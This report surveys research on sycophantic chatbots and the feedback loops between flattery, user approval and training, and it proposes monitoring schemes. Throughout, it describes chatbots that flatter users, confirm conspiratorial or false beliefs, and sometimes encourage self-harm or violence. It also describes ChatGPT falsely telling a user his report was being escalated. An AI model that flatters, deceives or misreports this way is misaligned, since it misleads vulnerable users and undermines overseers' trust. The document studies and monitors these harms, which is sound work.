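In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. One group saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A second group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong, and a third group's also said that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. A fourth group saw no banner.

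The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The two fuller warnings reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16–0.18 standard deviations and people's stated likelihood of using it again by 0.11–0.15. People's belief that they were in the right fell by only 0.08–0.09, which could be due to chance, and their willingness to repair the relationship hardly changed.

The data do not fully support the paper's conclusion that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them. The team decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the results ruled out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. For participants' belief that they were right, the plausible range for the fuller warnings extends to a benefit of about 0.2, so these warnings might work as well on judgement as on trust, though any benefit is probably small. The study also had no neutral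 chatbot, so it does not show how much influence the warnings could have removed.

In the mathematical model, warned users do better because they know exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies, a level of detail no banner can give. Warnings may be more useful against the slower loop between trust and use, if people who say they are less likely to return actually stay away.

### Telling the chatbot to disagree

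A company can also add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives with every conversation. *The Granularity Gap* compared two such prompts in its audit of Gemini, using 350 requests designed to invite flattery. The first, a few sentences long, told the model to put truth before agreement and to challenge false premises. The second required the model to identify the user's persona, check the facts and choose a stance, all in writing, before answering.

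The short instruction worked better than the routine in seven of the eight model versions. Sycophancy, scored from 1 (none) to 5 (most), averaged 2.21 with no instruction, 1.42 with the routine and 1.16 with the short instruction. For users who demanded praise, the short instruction cut the score from 3.27 to 1.28.

These effects are large for a few sentences of text, but a Gemini model did the scoring, and the five people who checked a sample of its scores included the study's author and three relatives. Every request invited flattery, so the audit also cannot show whether the instruction makes a model contradict users who are right.

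The instruction may become less effective when users keep objecting. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that models became more likely to adopt the user's view over ten turns of objections. Users can also ask for honesty, but such requests had little effect on the model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to please.

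### What the chatbot remembers

Starting a new conversation clears the chatbot's side of the loop, unless a memory feature carries it over. Many memory systems save short notes instead of whole conversations. If a user says it is fine to read a partner's messages and the chatbot objects, a note that records only the user's opinion will carry that opinion into the next conversation without the objection.

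Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Recalling Too Well*. They used simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models related questions. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly with no history switched to the user's wrong answer. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| Type of question | Given the whole earlier conversation | Given notes from one of three memory systems |
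|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.1% | 2.6–3.7% |
| Moral judgement | 5.7% | 18.1–41.2% |

In one system, Mem0, the rate was about the same whether the chatbot had supported the user's moral view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). If the user had then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. Mem0's notes evidently kept what the user said but lost most of what the chatbot said.

Switching memory off would remove this problem, but also much of memory's benefit. When the user had been right, the notes corrected 72–87% of the models' wrong answers to moral questions. Bensal and colleagues found that saving the chatbot's replies as well, or a summary of the whole exchange, substantially reduced sycophancy without making recall worse.

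The size of the problem varies between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that information about the user increased agreement in some models but not in GPT 5.1. None of this work measured how users' beliefs changed, although users also carry beliefs from one conversation to the next.

### Breaks and other people

In the model by Chandra and colleagues, even a week's break from the conversation would not change the user's belief unless the user learned something during it. A break reminder may also come too late. At one exchange a minute, a reminder after three hours would arrive after 180 exchanges, while half of the simulated users spiralled within 100. None of the experiments described here tested break reminders or session limits on real users.

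Unlike a break, other people can give the user information that does not depend on what the user already believes. The model's rules give a rough estimate of how much of this information the user needs. Suppose an unwarned user who is almost certain of a falsehood gets some facts from impartial sources and the rest from an always-sycophantic chatbot. To drift back towards the truth, the user must get more than about 58% of the facts from the impartial sources if the chatbot only selects which true facts to present, and more than 83% if it also makes facts up. Truthfulness is therefore worth having because it makes outside correction easier, even though it does not end spirals.

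A chatbot can encourage that contact or discourage it. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%, according to the paper's chart.

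Even a reliable crisis referral would come late in a spiral. Dohnány and colleagues point out that content filters mostly catch overt danger, such as an explicit mention of suicide, and miss a belief that grows a little with each reply. A chatbot might step in earlier by suggesting that a user show a new theory to a physicist or ask a sister for her side of a quarrel. Researchers could test such prompts by recording whether users contact the person suggested.

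### Dialogues that correct false beliefs

A chatbot that answers a false belief with evidence against it creates a balancing loop instead of a reinforcing one. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested such conversations in two experiments with 2,193 US adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued against the theory.

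In the first experiment, which used GPT-4, the team changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
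| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one, so most of the AI's influence seems to come from facts and arguments. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6–7 points or larger, so the other changes may have had smaller effects. As with the warning labels, telling people what the AI was doing made little measurable difference to its influence, which is good when the AI is right.

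The second experiment used GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, compared with 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it. A single tailored message achieved about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The conversations also reduced belief among people who had little trust in AI and those whose friends and family shared the belief.

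AI can also push people towards conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models instructed to mislead raised belief, on average, about as much as models instructed to debunk lowered it. An immediate correction more than undid the increase. In ordinary use, though, a correction follows a flattering conversation only if a developer, a friend or the user arranges one.

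These results may not apply to delusional spirals. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the two new experiments measured belief only immediately after the conversation. There is also a large public record of evidence against popular conspiracy theories, but none against a user's private theory. Psychiatrists define delusions partly by their resistance to contrary evidence. Corrective dialogue looks more promising early in a spiral, while the user can still be persuaded, than as a treatment for someone who is already ill.

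### What companion-chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI and have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break.

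A second California law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), replaces the rules for minors with stricter ones, most of which apply from July 2027. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, which include switching off persistent memory and push notifications by default. They must also assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot and undergo independent audits. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the bills the governor signed that day include limits on chatbot sessions.

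New York already requires companion chatbots to remind users of all ages every three hours that they are talking to AI, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. In October 2026 the governor signed another law, S9051B. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes it as restricting twelve categories of features for users under 18. The restricted features include "flattery or sycophancy", according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Many more rules may follow, as Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

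The evidence for these measures is uneven.

| Requirement | Who is covered | Evidence that it weakens the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | All users in New York; Californians who might otherwise be misled, and known minors | One experiment, with no detectable effect |
| Break reminder every three hours | Known minors in California, until the new rules replace it | None from the studies above |
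| Referral to crisis services | All users in both states | Chat logs show that chatbots often fail to refer; effect on users unknown |
| Memory off by default | Children in California, from July 2027 | Simulated conversations |
| Limits on flattery | Under-18s in New York | Experiments show that flattery affects adults; none tests the law |

The first official data will be of limited use. From July 2027, chatbot operators must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. A rise in referrals could mean that chatbots had become better at detecting crises or that more users were in crisis, and it would not show whether anyone called the helpline.

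The strictest rules also protect only minors, while many of the known cases involve adults. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the four people who gave their age were between 30 and 55. But extending the restrictions to everyone has risks too. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that users who lose a warm chatbot may move to unregulated models instead of turning to other people. They don't estimate how many would do so.

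Operators could measure the effects of the new defaults while introducing them. A company could turn memory off for randomly chosen groups of users at different times, compare how often its chatbot endorsed false beliefs across the groups, and ask users who left which service they used instead.

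## Monitoring for the start of a loop

Monitoring means measuring a suspected loop at regular intervals, so that someone can act while the harm is still small. The people who run a monitoring scheme should settle six things, in this order, before the first results arrive:

1. an indicator for each link in the loop
2. a baseline, which is a record of each indicator before a change such as a new model
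3. a holdout group, whose members stay on the unchanged system
4. a threshold that triggers an alarm
5. a named person who must act on the alarm
6. a rule for ending the response

If a team leaves the threshold until later, people will tend to read a jump in the chart as noise if they want to launch the product and as a trend if they want to stop it.

### Choosing the indicators

Flattery could increase because of a loop or because a developer decided to make a chatbot warmer, so tracking flattery alone isn't enough to identify a loop. The table therefore gives an indicator for each link. Where possible, the indicator measures how strongly one quantity affects the next, not just the level of each. The delays are rough guesses.

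| Link | Indicator | Source | Delay | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery → approval | Gap in thumbs-up rate between flattering and frank replies | Developer | Days | Different people start giving ratings |
| Approval → reward for flattery | Share of test pairs in which the reward model prefers the flattering reply | Developer | One training run | The frank replies in the test are badly written |
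| Reward for flattery → flattery | Endorsement of users who are at fault, on fixed test messages | Anyone who can query the model | One release | The scoring model has changed |
| User's confidence → endorsement | Extra endorsement when the same message sounds more certain | Anyone who can query the model | One release | The certain version also contains more evidence |
| Endorsement → user's confidence | Change in confidence from one survey to the next | Panel of volunteers | Weeks | People became surer for good reasons |
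| AI answers used → visits to open sites | Search visits to pages whose topics trigger AI summaries, compared with other pages | Site owners | Days | School holidays |
| Visits → new contributions | New editors on pages that lost visits, compared with other pages | Public edit histories | Months | The site changed its editing rules |
| Distrust of news → AI answers used | Chatbot use among people whose trust has fallen | Repeated surveys | Months | A new phone comes with a chatbot |
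| Readers' reactions → feed rank | Rank of hostile posts compared with calm posts on the same topic | Browser extension | Days | An election |

### Baselines and holdout groups

Nobody can measure a baseline after a loop has started. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it worked with MIT on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) described the work more than two years after ChatGPT's release. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use it more. Without earlier figures, OpenAI and MIT could not tell whether attachment had grown since the launch.

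A company can avoid this gap by storing monthly totals for each indicator, even if it deletes the conversations.

A holdout group shows what would have happened without the change. An election or an exam season affects its members as much as everyone else, so it cancels out of the comparison. But a holdout group on the old model can show only that an update made a difference, not whether users' ratings caused it. To test that, the developer needs another group on a version trained the same way but without those ratings.

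The rarer the problem, the larger each group must be. If 9% of advice conversations are sycophantic and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, each group needs about 13,500 conversations. If 0.07% of users show signs of a crisis in a given week, detecting a rise to 0.077% takes about 2.4 million users in each group, which only the largest companies can manage.

Holdout groups also miss loops that spread through public knowledge or other people, because their members read the same websites as everyone else and talk to people outside the group. Old models go out of date and may lack safety fixes, which limits how long a company can fairly keep people on them.

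### Who must act, and when to stop

A flag helps only if it reaches someone with the authority to respond. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words from Allan Brooks's delusional spiral and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review inside OpenAI.

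The person needs enough staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must read. The person also needs the power to stop a launch, which the testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update evidently lacked.

The rule for ending a response should be stricter than the rule for starting it. If a response starts when sycophancy is 2 points above the holdout group and ends when it falls to 1.9, small fluctuations will switch the response on and off. An indicator that triggers an alarm is also likely to be unusually high that month, partly by chance, so it will probably fall a little even without a response. A fall in the first month is therefore weak evidence that the response worked.

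### Why a high level is not enough

A threshold based only on how often a chatbot endorses users' mistakes can miss the start of a loop. Suppose one chatbot endorses them 30% of the time, year after year. Another does so only 5% of the time, but its rate rises by a fifth with each version, to 6%, 7.2% and 8.6%. A threshold set between the two starting rates would flag the first chatbot, although only the second shows any sign of growth. At that pace, the second would overtake the first after ten versions.

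Growth alone does not prove there is a loop, because the same curve would appear if a developer made each version a little warmer or if the number of lonely users increased.

The order of events is more informative. In the training loop, flattery should rise first. The ratings should then contain more approval of flattering replies, the reward model should score such replies higher after its next training run, and the next version of the chatbot should flatter even more. If all of these rise in the same week, a shared cause is more likely. The second rise in flattery matters most because it closes the loop. Even the right order can occur by chance, so the strongest test is to block one link for a random group and see whether the later steps still follow.

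### How recovery slows as gain rises

Shocks to a loop take longer to fade as its gain approaches 1, so slower fading may be a warning sign before the gain reaches 1. We can calculate how much longer they take from the earlier equation for a single loop, x(t+1) = g·x(t) + shock.

The half-life of a shock, the time until half of it has gone, is ln(0.5)/ln(g) periods, where g is the gain. Slower fading also means that old shocks pile up on top of new ones, so the indicator fluctuates more. Once the fluctuations have settled, their variance V must reproduce itself each period:

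V = g²V + variance of the shocks

This gives V = (variance of the shocks)/(1 − g²).

| Gain | Half-life of a shock (periods) | Variance, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.26 |

If the gain rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a shock takes more than six months to lose half its size instead of one month, and the variance nearly quadruples. The average level need not change. The correlation between one month's value and the next equals the gain in this model, so it also rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Ecologists and climate researchers call this pattern critical slowing down and have looked for it in lakes and ice sheets.

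Instead of waiting for a shock, a developer could give a random group of users a franker version of its AI system for one week, restore the usual version, and measure how long the difference in their behaviour lasts. If the developer repeats the test every quarter and the difference lasts longer each time, the loop's gain may be rising. Testing a franker version is safer than testing a more flattering one, although the X experiment showed that adding and removing something can have effects of different sizes.

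### Criticisms of early-warning signals

Most records are too short for these signals. With two years of monthly data (24 values) and a true gain of 0.5, the calculated month-to-month correlation would typically fall anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.75. With a true gain of 0.9, it would average only about 0.75, because short series make this correlation look too low. A loop close to the danger point can therefore look the same as a harmless one.

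Measurement errors cause a similar problem. If half of an indicator's variance comes from sampling or scoring errors, a gain of 0.9 produces a correlation of only 0.45 between consecutive months. The errors reduce the correlation between values two months apart (0.405 here) by the same proportion, so dividing it by the one-month correlation recovers the gain of 0.9. But this partial remedy needs an even longer record.

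Variance can rise without any change in gain. If the shocks double in size, for example because of a run of dramatic news, the variance quadruples, which is almost exactly what a rise in gain from 0.5 to 0.9 would do. Larger shocks would leave the half-life unchanged, so monitors should require both a rise in variance and a longer half-life. A long half-life does not prove there is a loop either, since people give up habits slowly even when nothing reinforces them.

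The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same long enough to show a pattern. Chatbots change too often for that, since each new version can alter the gain, the size of the shocks and the mix of users.

The most serious objection to early-warning signals is that some shifts give no warning. A developer can double the weight on thumbs-up clicks in an afternoon and raise the gain from 0.6 to 1.2 without passing slowly through 0.9. In systems with a tipping point, such as the model of knowledge collapse by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, one large shock can push society past that point while small shocks still fade quickly. Early-warning signals work best for slow changes in habits and institutions. A launch test and a holdout group are better safeguards against a sudden change by a developer.

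### Too many alarms

A monitoring scheme with many indicators will produce false alarms even if nothing is wrong. With 50 indicators, each tested monthly at the usual 5% level, chance alone gives an average of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a month, or 30 a year, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If the indicators are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is 92%.

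Testing each indicator at 0.1% reduces this to one false alarm every 20 months, but it also misses more real problems. The 5% test would detect a real rise of two standard errors about half the time, while the 0.1% test would detect it only about 10% of the time.

Another option is to keep the 5% level and require the same indicator to cross it in two successive months. If the months were independent, this would give one false alarm every eight months. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent, because a chance rise often lasts into the next month, especially when the gain is high. A third option is to count an alarm only when two neighbouring links move in the expected order, which also makes the alarm more likely to concern a loop.

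### The WildChat test

Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model predicts that people and chatbots will narrow each other's beliefs. They looked for signs of this narrowing in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT's models through a website. The collection covers a year, with a four-month gap in the GPT-4 conversations.

They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and sorted them into a tree, with specific concepts grouped under broader ones. Their main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and only those in users' messages.

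To measure diversity, they found the smallest group in a tree of concepts that contains both members of a pair. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 1 if the smallest group containing a typical pair is the whole tree. It is 0.5 if that group has only 1,000 members, because the scale is logarithmic and 1,000 is the square root of a million. It is 0 if all the concepts are identical.

Over the year, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model. It did after all three switches with enough data to test. The results were less clear on other measures of diversity. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, the changes on four of the six measures could be due to chance, and one of those four changes was upwards.

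They then examined the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between individuals and changes over time. Diversity fell on all six measures after switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues describe the falls in diversity as sudden and sustained, and call the evidence preliminary. Their main test, however, detects a change in the trend's slope rather than a sudden drop. A change in slope when a new version replaces the old one suggests that the new version had some effect, but the two versions differed in many ways besides the new one's more recent human training data. Even if the new version narrowed what people wrote about, that would show only one link of a feedback loop. A useful comparison would be a new version trained without any recent text from users. If diversity fell just as much after its release, retraining on users' beliefs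 could not be the reason.

### Rates of distress and reliance at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a typical week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

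The company warns that small differences in method can change such figures considerably, because the events are rare. Suppose 700 in a million users are in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the measured rate is 0.16%. If an update causes the detector to wrongly flag 0.2% of everyone else, the measured rate rises to 0.26%, even though the number of users in crisis is the same.

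OpenAI also cautions that later figures may not be comparable with these. OpenAI could solve much of this problem by running the old and new detectors on the same conversations whenever it changes detectors.

The chatbot's replies are also hard to judge. OpenAI reports that an updated GPT-5 gave 65–80% fewer undesirable replies in these areas. But the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time.

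The rates are only a baseline and do not show whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's distress or whether distress is rising. OpenAI promised to test every future model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, which would produce a series of results to compare across models.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's researchers have come closest to measuring several links of one loop. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks, which they call forms of disempowerment potential: that the user would come to believe something false, let Claude make moral judgements for them, or hand over personal decisions.

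Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In one type of case, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that family members or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

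Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the team studied the trend using a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The rise followed the release of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months.

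Sharma and colleagues offer several explanations for the rise. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who give ratings may have changed. Better models could also have caused the rise by making fewer mistakes. Suppose 3 of 100 rated conversations are worrying and 60 are complaints about simple errors. If the complaints fall by half and nothing else changes, the 3 worrying conversations are now among 70, so their share rises from 3% to 4.3%. A shift towards riskier topics cannot explain the whole rise, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

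The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Approval was above average as well when there were signs that a user had already adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but not false beliefs they still hold.

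In a further test, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Sharma and colleagues therefore have evidence on risky replies, approval and reward, all from one company. They did not show that the approval caused the later rise, the step that would complete the loop.

They also found that most conversations with a risk of false belief got worse as they went on, whereas most of those involving moral judgements or decisions stayed stable. The first finding fits the conversation loop. But the team analysed only conversations that reached at least a moderate level of risk, which favours conversations that got worse. The AI's ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

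### Newer figures

Anthropic later sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, according to a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Anthropic prepared training data on relationship guidance for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reports that the model's sycophancy rate in this area was half that of Opus 4.6. Monitoring should lead to this kind of response. The rates come from an automatic classifier, however, and cannot be compared directly with the disempowerment figures.

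Risk differs widely between topics, so a single overall rate can mislead when the mix of topics changes. Writing fell from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests after July 2024, and practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Suppose 8% of relationship conversations and 1% of all others are risky. If relationship conversations grow from 5% to 10% of the total, the overall rate rises by about a quarter, from 1.35% to 1.7%, although no topic has become riskier. More people are then at risk, but the chatbot has not changed. Monitors should therefore report each topic separately.

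OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. Teenagers used it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A reminder after three hours, like the one in California's law, would therefore reach very few of them.

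*OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations in which they saw a break reminder. Many of these users might have stopped anyway, though OpenAI presents the figure as evidence that its measures work. Withholding the reminder from a small random group would show how many stop without it.

### Who can see the data

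Developers see the most usage data, and they choose what to publish. OpenAI releases totals for its consumer plans through a project called Signals, as in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Other figures become public only through leaks. In November 2026 an employee gave The New York Times an internal document in which about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI researchers warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice could inflame emotions, according to Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026).

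Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study serious risks. Companies can ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Article 34 requires these companies to assess their risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A pre-launch assessment could serve as a baseline if it included measurements that the company later repeated.

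These duties suit feeds better than chatbots. They cover a chatbot only if the European Commission treats it, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, researchers are more likely to obtain totals than private conversations.

Outsiders can test chatbots without permission. Conlon and Schwardmann needed only 60 standard opening messages to compare 102 models. In their experiment, on decisions where the chatbot's first reply was more supportive, people with opposite leanings converged less, so a first reply gives some indication of a chatbot's effect on users. Anyone could send the same messages to each new model and publish the trend.

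Test accounts can also reveal when alerts fail. The US non-profit Common Sense Media set up more than ten teen accounts and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with ChatGPT. 凤凰网 reports that alerts to parents often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any alert.

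With data donation, users download their own history and give it to researchers, as the 19 people in the study of delusional spirals did. This gives researchers each user's whole conversations over several months. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow users over time. But people who donate are unusual, and they may first delete the conversations that matter most.

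Panels follow the same volunteers over time. Kirk and colleagues brought back about a third of their original 1,500 participants. They paid them £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total. A panel can record beliefs, trust and chatbot use together, which no company's logs can do. Simulated users cannot replace panel members because they respond differently from real people. Ordinary surveys reach a more representative group but collect less information about each person. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, nearly a third of the 1,458 US teenagers in a Pew survey in autumn 2025 said they used chatbots every day, but their answers do not show what the chatbots told them.

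Even combined, these sources leave gaps in the monitoring of private chats. A company cannot see what a user believed before the first message, what they did after the last one, or what another company's chatbot told them. A model that runs on someone's own computer leaves no central record. The people worst affected may also be the least likely to join a panel. A slow loop across several chatbots, in a small group of isolated users, could therefore run for a long time before anyone measured it.

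### One alarm, from signal to decision

In this invented example, a company samples 20,000 conversations about relationships each month from users of its newest model and 20,000 from a holdout group on the previous model. It measures the rate of sycophancy in each sample, and chance typically moves the difference between the two rates by about 0.4 percentage points. The company has decided in advance that a difference of at least 2 percentage points two months in a row triggers an alarm. The head of model behaviour must then respond within ten working days and can withdraw a model without the product team's approval.

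The company releases an update on 1 May. In May, 28.0% of conversations with the new model are sycophantic, compared with 25.1% in the holdout group. In June the figures are 28.1% and 25.1%, so the alarm goes off on 1 July.

The staff first check the measurement. They run the current classifier on a stored sample from April and get the same rate as in April, so the classifier has not drifted. They read 200 of the flagged conversations and agree with most of the flags. Both groups ask about the same kinds of relationship problem, so a change in topics is not the cause. The update has made the chatbot about 3 points more flattering.

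The staff then look for the return path from users' ratings to the chatbot. The company trains its reward model on these ratings, and those from users of the new model include more approval of flattering replies. The staff train two trial versions of the next chatbot, identical except that one learns from ratings by users of the new model and the other from an equal number of ratings by the holdout group. On 20,000 test messages, the first version's rate of sycophantic replies is 1.8 percentage points higher.

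A rise of 3 points has therefore led to a further rise of 1.8 points, a gain of 0.6. If nobody acted and the gain stayed the same, the total rise would approach 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 points. This estimate is uncertain because the second rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.7 points, which puts the gain between 0.3 and 0.9 and the total between about 4 and 30 points.

The head of model behaviour can act without knowing whether the gain could exceed 1, because even at the central estimate the loop more than doubles the harm, and both remedies are easy to reverse. On 10 July the company returns everyone to the previous model and leaves the new ratings out of the next training run. If the two trial versions had scored the same, the head would still have withdrawn the update but kept the ratings, because the update would have been harmful without starting a loop.

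A corrected version launches in September with a new holdout group. The response ends when the corrected version has stayed within 1 point of that group for three months. The ratings are used in training again only if a new trial version trained with them is less than 1 point more sycophantic than one trained without them.
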